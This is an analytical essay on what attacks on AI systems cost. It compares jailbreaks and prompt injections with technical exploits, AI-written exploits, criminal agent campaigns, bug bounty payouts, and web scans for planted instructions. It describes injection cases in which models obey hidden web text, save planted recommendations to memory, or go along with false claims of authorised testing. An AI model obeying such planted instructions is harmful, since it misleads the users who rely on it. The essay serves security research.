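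In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He asked for exploits in six scenarios with different goals and defences. The agents wrote more than 40, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario. Most took less than an hour. A run that used the full 30-million-token allowance cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

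In the hardest scenario, Heelan switched on a range of modern defences and removed QuickJS's own functions for handling files, then asked for an exploit that would still write a file. GPT-5.2 produced one in just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents at once and put the true cost nearer $150. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the flaw, which one of his agents had found earlier. He warns that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome or Firefox, and that the agents relied on known gaps in the defences.

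Heelan thinks exploit writing suits AI because an agent can check by itself whether an exploit works and keep searching as long as someone pays for tokens. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* makes the same argument and adds that an agent never gets bored. The agent can also search on the attacker's own copy of the software, where the defender cannot see its failures, while jailbreakers of hosted models usually have to practise where the developer can see them. Heelan is less sure about the later stages of a break-in, when an agent is moving through a victim's network and one mistake can reveal it.

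In April 2026, Anthropic published results for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). One test used flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.6, had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a computer remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

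The clearest prices come from its searches for new flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If the search produced 40 findings, they cost less than $500 each on average. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program many video services use, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, though the one Anthropic describes in detail would be hard to exploit.

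Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, followed in May with results from three standard tests:

| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Take control of Chrome's JavaScript engine through 41 known flaws | 21 of 41 | No other model managed any with the standard tools |
| ExploitGym | Run forbidden code through 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 157 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
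| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated funds from 12 programs that hold money on a blockchain | $35 million | $20 million for the next-best model |

These tests are in some ways easier than a real attack, because the model starts with a known flaw and ExploitGym's main test switches off some defences. Outside these tests, Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but strong defences stopped it from turning any of them into a working remote exploit, even after several thousand scans. It did write exploits that gave someone who already had access to a Linux machine full control of it.

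Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so these results did not at first show what criminals could do. Other models have also improved. Forescout, a security company, reports that half of the models in its 2026 tests could write working exploits unaided, whereas 93% of those it tested a year earlier failed at exploit development. The best in 2026 included Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

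### One hacker and 1,200 websites

Criminals began using AI agents to hack before they had the strongest models. In early October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the web for control panels of Cairn, a free program that directs AI agents. Operators had left many of the panels open to anyone, so he could watch several hackers at work. He passed his findings to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

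A user gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. Agents then decide what to try, carry it out and post what they learn to a shared board, which the other agents read before choosing the next step. The user can add hints. The busiest hacker, a Chinese speaker, described the preferred methods in fewer than 100 characters and directed the agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The campaign began on September 25. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

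A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and came across a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run their own commands on its server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, thought the work was well beyond an amateur with ready-made tools.

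He estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, apparently from a mixture of the Chinese model DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Taking the round numbers:

cost per attempt = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.17

success rate = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3%

cost per victim = $4.17 / 0.083 ≈ $50

This $50 is better evidence of cost than the similar figures for QuickJS and OpenBSD because it includes the attempts on about 1,100 sites where the agents failed, while those figures each cover a single successful run. It is also much less than the $3,450 that 23 hours of a human expert's time would cost at $150 an hour, although an expert might have needed fewer hours or given up sooner.

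The estimate leaves out servers, the hacker's own time and the cost of making money from the access. In *Inside Cairn*, Fagerland (2026) thinks the hacker aimed to keep a foothold in shops' payment systems and profit from it later. Some of the footholds may be worth little. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a separate site that held only product support information, Deere had no indication that anyone had seen sensitive data, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. In the 2021 price survey, criminals were paying up to $400 for access to an American company, though that usually meant access to its network, which can be worth more than access to a website.

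The hacker's choice of targets also affected the success rate. The instructions Fagerland found described a list of real shops with 200,000 to 1.5 million visits, which a program had already checked for a working order page. A different campaign did better with fewer targets. Mirko Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that researchers at Palo Alto Networks traced 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The attackers broke into or took data from 10 of them. In at least one case, somebody had given the agents group passwords beforehand. Most of the flaws were familiar, such as weak passwords and old, unrepaired software. The researchers concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more sophisticated.

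### Flaws in the software around a model

AI products give these agents new software to attack. A company that runs its own model uses an inference server, a program that loads the model and answers queries. It may also run a proxy, which passes requests to several outside models and stores the passwords for each. Tool connectors, many of which follow a standard called MCP, let the model use databases, files and other company systems. An attacker who breaks into one of these may not have to deceive the model.

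Some AI systems are open to anyone who finds them. Ollama, a popular inference server, requires no password by default, and researchers have found about 175,000 copies reachable from the internet, according to the security company Sysdig. Intruders use them to run models at the owner's expense. Sysdig once estimated that such theft could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Stolen computing power can also make other attacks cheaper, because the hacker doesn't pay the $50 per website.

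Breaking into a proxy or a connector can be worth more. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that LiteLLM, a widely used proxy, can hold a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models at once, so one flaw may expose them all. Connectors can lead to source code, customer records or direct control of a server. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) counted 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from someone looking for exposed connectors, according to Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Much of this was searching, so the traffic is better evidence of interest than of successful break-ins.

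AI agents have broken into at least one AI product. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) describes agents that tried and failed for a day to break into a medical-imaging application, then got in through a zero-day. A determined human might also have found the flaw, but few would have spent a day on an obscure program without knowing whether it had one worth finding.

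A language attack can also be the first step of a technical exploit. Wiz points to prompt injections that make an agent misuse its tools. Carlini and colleagues found an example among their Chrome extensions, one of which sent pictures to an AI service for a description and put the answer straight into the web page. Just by reading a hostile picture as usual, the model could copy code from it into the description, and the victim's browser would then run that code. A programmer can fix the flaw permanently by making the extension display the answer as plain text, even though nobody can guarantee what the model will write.

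Attackers also use words on their own AI tools. In the campaign against 19 organisations, they told the models that they were doing authorised security testing. Neither DeepSeek nor the other Chinese model, GLM, refused, so this cost the attackers almost nothing. A better-protected model would need a real jailbreak, but an attacker can spread its cost over many victims. If the October hacker had needed a full day of an expert's time, at $1,200, to break a model's safeguards, the cost per website would have risen only from $50 to $62.

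### Are words still the cheaper weapon?

| | Language attack | Technical exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Little for weakly defended models; expert work for the strongest | Once years of training; now a short instruction to an agent for weak websites, though experts still help with hard targets |
| Fixed cost | $58 to $278 in fees for a universal jailbreak of two models; $1,050 or more in labour for better-defended ones | Almost none with free tools and known flaws; $10,000 to $20,000 for a broad search of major software; offers of up to $7 million for phones |
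| Success rate | From 0.21% of queries (GPT-Red against GPT-6 Astra) to about 56% (airline support agents) | About 8% of websites in the October campaign; 10 of at least 19 organisations in another |
| Reuse across targets | One planted text can reach every agent that reads it, but a jailbreak of one model may fail on the next | Works on every unrepaired copy of the same program; a flaw in one company's own website works only there |
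| Time until repair | Developers can block a wording quickly, but similar ones may still work | A repair ends the flaw for those who install it; small developers may never write one |
| Traceability | The provider sees a jailbreaker's account and queries; planted text may have no account behind it | Attackers can develop it unseen; the break-in itself can leave records |

Even actively maintained software takes time to patch. When Anthropic published its Mythos Preview results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, partly because human experts check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Given 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those, which would have exposed anyone who had not installed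 the patches.

The traceability figures come mostly from careless attackers. Fagerland could follow the October hacker because at least 14 control panels were open, with instructions and stolen passwords visible. Hackers who lock their panels are much harder to count, so there may be cheaper or more successful campaigns that nobody has described.

AI has changed both how much an exploit costs and how that cost scales with the number of targets. The hypothetical $50,000 exploit became cheaper per victim as the number of targets grew. The October hacker paid almost nothing in advance and about $4 per site. Because the agents had to search each site from scratch, the cost stayed near $50 per victim whether the campaign covered a hundred sites or a thousand. The cost of language attacks follows much the same pattern, and someone with a few hundred dollars can now afford either kind of attack.

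Attacking with language remains cheaper when the attacker wants something that only the model can provide. A jailbreak might make a company's chatbot explain how to build a weapon, which breaking into the company's web server wouldn't do. Language also has an advantage when an AI agent has access to a system that is hard to break into. Crowdfense offers millions of dollars for a way into an iPhone, but if the owner lets an assistant read incoming email and send replies, a stranger can try to mislead the assistant for the cost of sending an email. The attacker gets only what the assistant can access, and the attempt may fail hundreds of times.

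Attacking through code is now competitive with attacking through language when the attacker wants a company's data or payment systems and the company runs ordinary, poorly maintained software. An AI agent given a one-line goal can do what used to take a skilled intruder, and a chatbot with no access to anything valuable is a poor alternative target. The same applies to many companies that run their own AI tools. If the inference server has no password or the connector has an old flaw, an attacker can get in more cheaply that way, even if the model resists every prompt injection.

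## What do bug bounty payouts say about the price of each kind of attack?

AI companies also buy attacks, by paying outsiders bug bounties to report flaws. OpenAI offers up to $7,500 for a prompt injection that hijacks one of its agents and up to $100,000, before bonuses, for a flaw in its software. By those maximums, a language attack is worth about a thirteenth as much as a technical exploit. But OpenAI also offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, more than it pays for most critical software flaws. Whether these payouts measure the cost of an attack depends on an argument made twenty years before ChatGPT.

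### From a reward to the cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes comparing software by its cost to break, defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in the system. Schechter argued that unless buyers could compare how hard products were to break into, a secure product had no advantage in the market and its maker had little reason to invest in security. Cryptographers already estimate the cost to break codes by pricing the tools an adversary would need. Ordinary software is too messy for that method, so Schechter suggested using rewards to measure its cost to break.

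Suppose a company offers $10,000 for every new flaw found in its product. A tester who can find one for $6,000 gains $4,000 by reporting it, and the company repairs it. Reports should keep coming as long as anyone can find a flaw for less than $10,000. Once reports stop and the company has repaired every reported flaw, the cheapest remaining flaw should cost at least $10,000 to find, which makes the reward a lower bound on the cost to break the product.

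A reward can also put an upper bound on the cost of breaking a product, even a competitor's. If a tester sells a working exploit for $10,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same sum, so the cost is at most $10,000. Schechter thought companies should buy exploits of rival products and have a trusted third party confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw.

A company that starts with a high reward will overpay for easy flaws. Schechter therefore suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. If finding a flaw costs one tester $2,000 and the next-best tester $3,000, the first can't wait for the reward to climb far above $3,000, because the second would report the flaw first. The reward paid for the most recent report becomes an estimate of the cost to break the system.

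The argument holds only under demanding conditions. The company must repair every flaw it buys, testers must know the price before they start work, and enough capable people must be free to take part. A tester might also sell the same flaw to several buyers, charging each less than the reward. In response, Schechter proposed accepting anonymous reports, so that any of those buyers could profit by passing the flaw on to the company.

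Even with an accurate cost to break, judging whether an attack pays requires knowing how often it can be reused. Schechter reasoned that a system costing $1,000 to break could safely protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief could spread the cost over ten or more thefts. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, by Schechter and Smith, studies that exception. Many organisations install the same packaged software, so a thief can use one flaw against all of them, and the cost must be weighed against the total haul. A universal jailbreak can be reused in the same way.

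### What companies offer

One of OpenAI's three programmes, the Security Bug Bounty, covers software. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced an increase in the programme's maximum payout to $100,000 in March 2025. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that most critical flaws in core products earn no more than $30,000, and the $100,000 is for exceptional ones. Bonuses introduced in November 2026 can take the total to $172,000.

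OpenAI (2026) opened the second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, to the public in March. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data. SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $7,500, with the maximum going to severe problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently and knows how to mitigate.

The third programme pays only for universal jailbreaks in biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised that reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into a continuing private programme. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

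Anthropic makes a similar division. Its public bounty policy, published in May 2026, covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report by email. A separate programme, open by application or invitation, pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that work across a set of harmful biology questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post gives Google's maximum for an AI flaw as $20,000. One qualifying example is a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's assistant do something the recipient didn't intend.

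Microsoft offered $250 to $30,000 for flaws in its 365 Copilot assistant at a hacking event in February and March 2026. The company's largest award for any flaw in the year to June was $200,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*).

| Company | Top reward for language attacks | Top reward for software flaws | Main exclusions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7,500 for hijacking an agent; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Most other jailbreaks; injections that work less than half the time |
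| Anthropic | $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology | No maximum in the policy text | Jailbreaks and harmful content in the public programme |
| Google | $20,000 for flaws in AI products | $31,337 for open-source software, until Google suspended the programme in 2026 | Jailbreaks; false statements by a model |
| Microsoft | $30,000 for any flaw in 365 Copilot | $200,000 (largest award paid, not a limit) | Copilot event open only to its participants |

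Some developers have offered nothing for jailbreaks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven of them. It listed no bounty on universal jailbreaks at xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu, while Meta restricted its programmes to privacy and security flaws. FAR.AI later broke one of xAI's Grok models more cheaply than any competitor's model. Without a reward, though, Schechter's method can't give an upper or lower bound for these companies.

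The maximum rewards in the table mostly rise with the harm a flaw could do. A software flaw that exposes millions of accounts is worth more to OpenAI than a trick that misleads one person's agent, even if both took an afternoon to find. A universal jailbreak in biology earns a large reward because OpenAI fears what someone could do with it. Schechter's argument holds only if every flaw has the same price, so that testers decide whether to take part based only on the cost of finding one. When rewards vary with harm, a dangerous flaw may earn a high reward even if it was easy to find.

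### What companies have paid

Actual payments are much smaller than the maximum payouts. The Effective Altruism Forum post reports that one OpenAI programme had rewarded six findings, with an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. The programme is the Safety Bug Bounty, since the post quotes its rule that a problem must be reproducible at least half the time. Its minimum payout is also $250, so everyone it paid in those three months must have received the minimum. The figures date from between late April and early July 2026, because the post describes the biology bounty as a contest of about three months, which was due to end on July 27, and gives its reward as $25,000, which OpenAI doubled on July 9.

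Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives earlier figures for both public programmes, taken from the bounty platform Bugcrowd a few days after the March launch. The safety programme had made two awards, averaging $500. The security programme had made 417 awards in total, averaging $590.95 over the last three months. The averages differed by less than a fifth, although the maximum rewards differed by a factor of thirteen. Two awards are too few for a firm comparison, but the security average is based on more awards and was still less than 1% of the $100,000 maximum.

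The security programme's average payout also fell while its maximum rose. When the programme opened in April 2023, the maximum was $20,000, and Fortune (2023) reported an average of $1,287.50 for the first 14 flaws. By March 2026 the maximum had risen fivefold and the average had fallen by more than half. The price of breaking into OpenAI would therefore seem to have risen steeply if judged by the maximum, but to have fallen if judged by the average. The average may have recovered since November, when OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws.

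Microsoft pays far more per report. Abdullahi puts its total for the year to June 2026 at over $20 million for 2,531 reports, or about $7,900 each. This total covers everything from Windows to cloud services, so it doesn't show what Microsoft paid for language attacks. It was a record partly because Microsoft widened its rules to cover more kinds of flaw, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

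A few payments for individual prompt injections are public. The researcher Aonan Guan disclosed attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. These agents read data from software projects, and hostile text in that data could make them reveal access keys and other secrets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three companies published a warning for users of older versions.

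Those keys might be worth much more to a criminal, given Sysdig's estimate that stolen access to models could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. The $100 matches what Anthropic's current policy offers for a report that leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation. If Anthropic paid for that reason, the amount reflects how it classified the problem and has little to do with what the attack was worth or cost to find.

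HackerOne says that in 2025 confirmed reports of AI flaws rose 210%, prompt injection findings rose 540%, and the number of programmes accepting AI reports rose 270%, according to *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on a personal blog. HackerOne earns money by running such programmes, so it has an interest in showing a booming market. These percentages don't measure payouts. The rise in findings could mean that AI products have become easier to attack, but with nearly four times as many programmes accepting reports, findings would rise sharply even if every product stayed equally secure.

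### Why a payment is a poor guide to cost

Schechter's upper bound assumes that a tester accepts a known price and could have refused it. In the AI programmes, the company usually decides the amount after it has seen the report, and Anthropic's policy forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Guan learned that one of the attacks would earn $100 only after the work was done. A researcher who spent $2,000 worth of time on a flaw may still accept $100 because the alternative is nothing, so the payment doesn't show that anybody could have produced the attack for that sum.

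Duplicate reports weaken the lower bound because Anthropic, like most companies, pays only the first person to report a flaw. If a tester has a one-in-three chance of being first, a $10,000 reward is worth about $3,300 on average, and a flaw that costs $5,000 to find may go unreported. Reports can therefore stop while the cost to break is still well below the advertised reward.

Bounty programs that exclude ordinary jailbreaks leave the cheapest language attacks out of the payout record. People already post jailbreaks on social media for fun, so a company that paid even $250 for each would find plenty of sellers. Companies still offer rewards for universal jailbreaks because the target is narrow and they can define success in advance. Comparing a $50,000 jailbreak bounty with a $590 average for software therefore means comparing the hardest language attacks with ordinary software flaws.

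Reproducibility rules can also exclude attacks that work only some of the time. A software exploit that works once will usually work again on an identical system, so a company can reasonably require that it does. A prompt injection may work on only one attempt in ten. OpenAI's safety programme would normally reject it under the 50% rule, yet an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Bugcrowd's listing for the programme does allow for less reliable attacks with a high impact, but the researcher has to prove that the result was not due to chance.

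*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* recommends paying according to a success rate measured over at least 20 attempts. Its example is an injection that works 8% of the time on an agent that makes a million tool calls a day. The post says this would cause 80,000 unauthorised transfers, which assumes that every call carries the attack. If one call in 10,000 did, there would be 100 attempts and about eight unauthorised transfers a day. That is still serious, yet the 50% rule would exclude the attack. Twenty attempts may also be too few to check such a claim. An attack with an 8% success rate fails 20 times in a row about 19% of the time, so a company would wrongly dismiss almost one in five genuine reports of such an attack.

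The condition that language attacks meet least well is that a flaw can be repaired, because anyone can reword a jailbreak that the company has bought and blocked. OpenAI has used this as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from its bug bounty since 2023, when it asked researchers to send model safety problems through a separate form, as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports. The safety programme's rules now describe such problems as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Reports of language attacks might never stop, whatever the bounty, and unless they stop, the payout doesn't set a lower bound on the price of an attack.

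Honest researchers and criminals sell in different markets. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules in good faith, and in January 2026 HackerOne extended similar protection to AI research. Researchers value this legal safety, as well as public credit that helps them get a job, so they may accept much less from the company than they would want from a criminal. The most valuable software exploits show a difference in price. Apple offers $2 million for an exploit as powerful as mercenary spyware, while the broker Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Brokers have no comparable public price list for language attacks, so the size of the discount for a jailbreak is unknown.

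### What an unclaimed reward proves

Defenders of bounties can reply that unclaimed rewards are the most informative. If a $50,000 reward has gone unclaimed for months, breaking the system probably costs a lot. Schechter made this argument about the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its cryptosystem's keys. He thought the reward gave buyers a reassuring lower bound on the cost of an attack and may have helped the system become a standard.

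Anthropic built filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Before releasing them, it challenged outsiders to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. The reward was up to $15,000, according to the announcement that Willison quotes. Nobody found such a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. Anthropic later reported that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in its own tests.

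The hours are better evidence than the unclaimed reward, which on its own would support a lower bound of only $15,000. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for experts, 3,000 hours of work would cost $450,000, thirty times the reward. By the rule of three, no success in 3,000 hours suggests a success rate below about one per 1,000 hours, which would put the labour cost of a universal jailbreak above $150,000. But this calculation treats every hour as equally productive, and many of the 183 participants were probably much less skilled than the best attackers.

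A second challenge showed how unreliable such a bound can be. For eight days in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with it. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another did so with a borderline universal one, and two more used several separate jailbreaks. The four teams shared $55,000. The first challenge had tested a prototype, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, anyone who took the unclaimed $15,000 as a measure of the approach's strength would have been wrong within days of the public test opening.

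Anthropic's highest advertised reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 in 2026. This resembles Schechter's rising reward, and it fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a newer system took experts about forty times longer to break. However, a company may also raise a reward because more capable models could do more damage. Even the newer system cost only about $1,050 in labour to break, at a time when developers were already offering many times that for similar jailbreaks.

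OpenAI's biology bounty is even harder to interpret. The company may have doubled the original $25,000 reward because nobody had claimed it, or to attract better applicants. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so a successful claim could remain secret. An unclaimed reward is reassuring only if outsiders can tell that it is unclaimed and that capable people have tried to win it.

The six awards in OpenAI's safety programme are weak evidence for the same reason. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the number is most likely low because the systems are robust, but too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may define qualifying flaws too narrowly. OpenAI's own tests give more weight to the last possibility. Known injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 9% of attempts when it used search and other functions. Unless some of those attacks worked far more often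 than the average, none would have met the 50% rule, so a company could pay almost no bounties even if its agent were regularly hijacked.

### When reports become almost free

Schechter counted what a tester spends to find a flaw and what the company pays for it, but not the cost of checking reports. Leaving that out was reasonable when writing a convincing report took skill. Language models can now write plausible reports about flaws that don't exist, and several companies have stopped paying bounties as a result.

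By October 2026, Google had suspended its bounty for open-source software, which paid up to $31,337. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). Garland reports that Intel, HackerOne and curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, had already suspended paid programmes. Intel, which had paid up to $150,000 for a flaw, made its decision in September, when *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) reported it in the Russian trade press. Google's other bounties remain open, and the company has promised news of a redesigned programme in early 2027.

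Other companies have kept paying but become more selective. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, after what Hale calls a "flood of AI-generated reports" (*GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission and, under its policy, can close theoretical reports written by AI without payment.

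A company might close a programme even while real flaws remain, because of the cost of checking reports. Suppose an engineer takes half an hour to check each report, at $150 an hour. If one report in five is genuine, the company spends $375 on checking for every real flaw. If only one in a hundred is genuine, it spends $7,500, which equals the top reward in OpenAI's safety programme, and it still has to pay the researcher. Raising the reward would attract more skilled people, but also more people who lose nothing by submitting chatbot-written reports. Prompt injections add to the cost of checking, because an engineer may have to repeat each one dozens of times to find out whether it works.

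Many AI-assisted reports describe real flaws, however. Microsoft paid record bounties in a year when AI-assisted reporting was growing. The number of researchers it paid rose from 344 to 562, and the average payout per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Both changes are consistent with AI helping more people find flaws, though Microsoft's wider rules could also explain them.

OpenAI has responded by paying more for reported flaws. It now multiplies the basic reward for a reliable demonstration, because that helps engineers isolate and fix the flaw. OpenAI also uses its own models to find and reproduce flaws. If rewards followed the cost of finding flaws, they should be falling now that AI agents can search software for a few dollars. One plausible explanation for the increase is that OpenAI's models already find the easy flaws, so it needs outsiders mainly for the ones its models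 miss.

Neither the higher rewards at OpenAI nor the closures elsewhere show that software has become harder to break. At curl and Intel, the work of sorting good reports from bad has made paying for reports unattractive. The flaws are still as useful to attackers as before, and criminals will still pay for them, while researchers can still report them but without a reward.

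## Who attacks when attacking is cheap?

Bug bounties appeal to people with skills to sell, but language attacks need so little skill that they should also attract people who would never have written an exploit. Someone who pays $50,000 for an exploit has to expect at least that much back. If an attack takes only one sentence on a web page the writer already owns, then a joke, a grudge or a slightly better chance of a sale can be reason enough. Cheaper attacks should therefore lead to more attackers, with less skill and smaller goals. It is less clear that they will lead to more thieves, because a thief still has to find a way to make money from a misled AI system.

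### What two scans of the web found

Two research teams have looked for indirect prompt injections on the public web using Common Crawl, a free archive of monthly web snapshots that each hold two to three billion pages. Google, which published its results in April 2026, first searched the snapshots for phrases that often appear in injections. It then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles and tutorials about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

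Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add useful context when summarising a page, which Google considers benign. Others told assistants to promote their business over competitors, and at least one of these instructions seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Another group wanted to keep AI systems away, and one site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources.

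Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with instructions to delete the files on a user's machine. It thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. Most of the people who wrote the instructions seemed to be experimenting or joking, and hardly any had copied the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the number of cases, and if the base was small, the increase may be only a few dozen pages.

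In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages, for 3,963 phrases. They then reviewed the matches by hand, checking similar ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Further examples from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The researchers had searched those engines specifically for injections, so the extra cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

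The table shows what the 15,387 instructions were for. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
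| Improving the reputation of a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Website operators placed 78% of these instructions on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. The most common wording is a request for random numbers, which would spoil the data of a company that copies the page without permission. These site owners are defending their content, but an assistant that obeys them may fail an ordinary user who asked it to read the page.

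Few of the instructions are original, as 54 templates account for 95% of them. About half are in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Overall, 87% are invisible to human readers. The instructions also tend to stay up. Among the pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They chose 100 at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. The models followed the planted instruction 81 times (1.6% of trials). Small models followed it in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Closed models followed it in 0.6% of trials across all formats.

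Plain text was the most dangerous format because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Longer formats, such as the page's full code, preserve those signs but sometimes exceeded what a model could read at once, so some of the apparent resistance was failure to finish the task. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These tests measured only summaries, so they don't show how often an agent would send an email or make a payment. Both scans also missed most social media, anything behind a login, and any wording the researchers hadn't thought to search for. The counts are therefore a lower limit, and they are better evidence of which motives are common than of how many attackers there are.

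### Businesses, authors and job applicants

The clearest example of new attackers comes from marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) described what it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, including one security vendor.

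The method depends on a button that offers to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saves this may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button. Because the reader's click submits the prompt, the model receives it as the reader's own request and could obey it even if it never obeys instructions in web pages.

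Developers offer free code and website plugins for making such buttons, and advertise them as a way to improve a site's standing with language models. The cost is trivial for a business. If a web developer charged $150 an hour and took two hours to install the button, one extra sale with a $300 profit would cover it. The business also earns its money directly when a customer follows the recommendation and buys something, so it has no stolen goods to sell.

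Microsoft did not measure how many recommendations the buttons changed. Success varied between assistants, and several methods that had once worked on Microsoft's Copilot no longer did. The harm could still be serious, because some of the companies gave health or financial advice. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust strangers' comments on it, so a company's button could create an opening for criminals.

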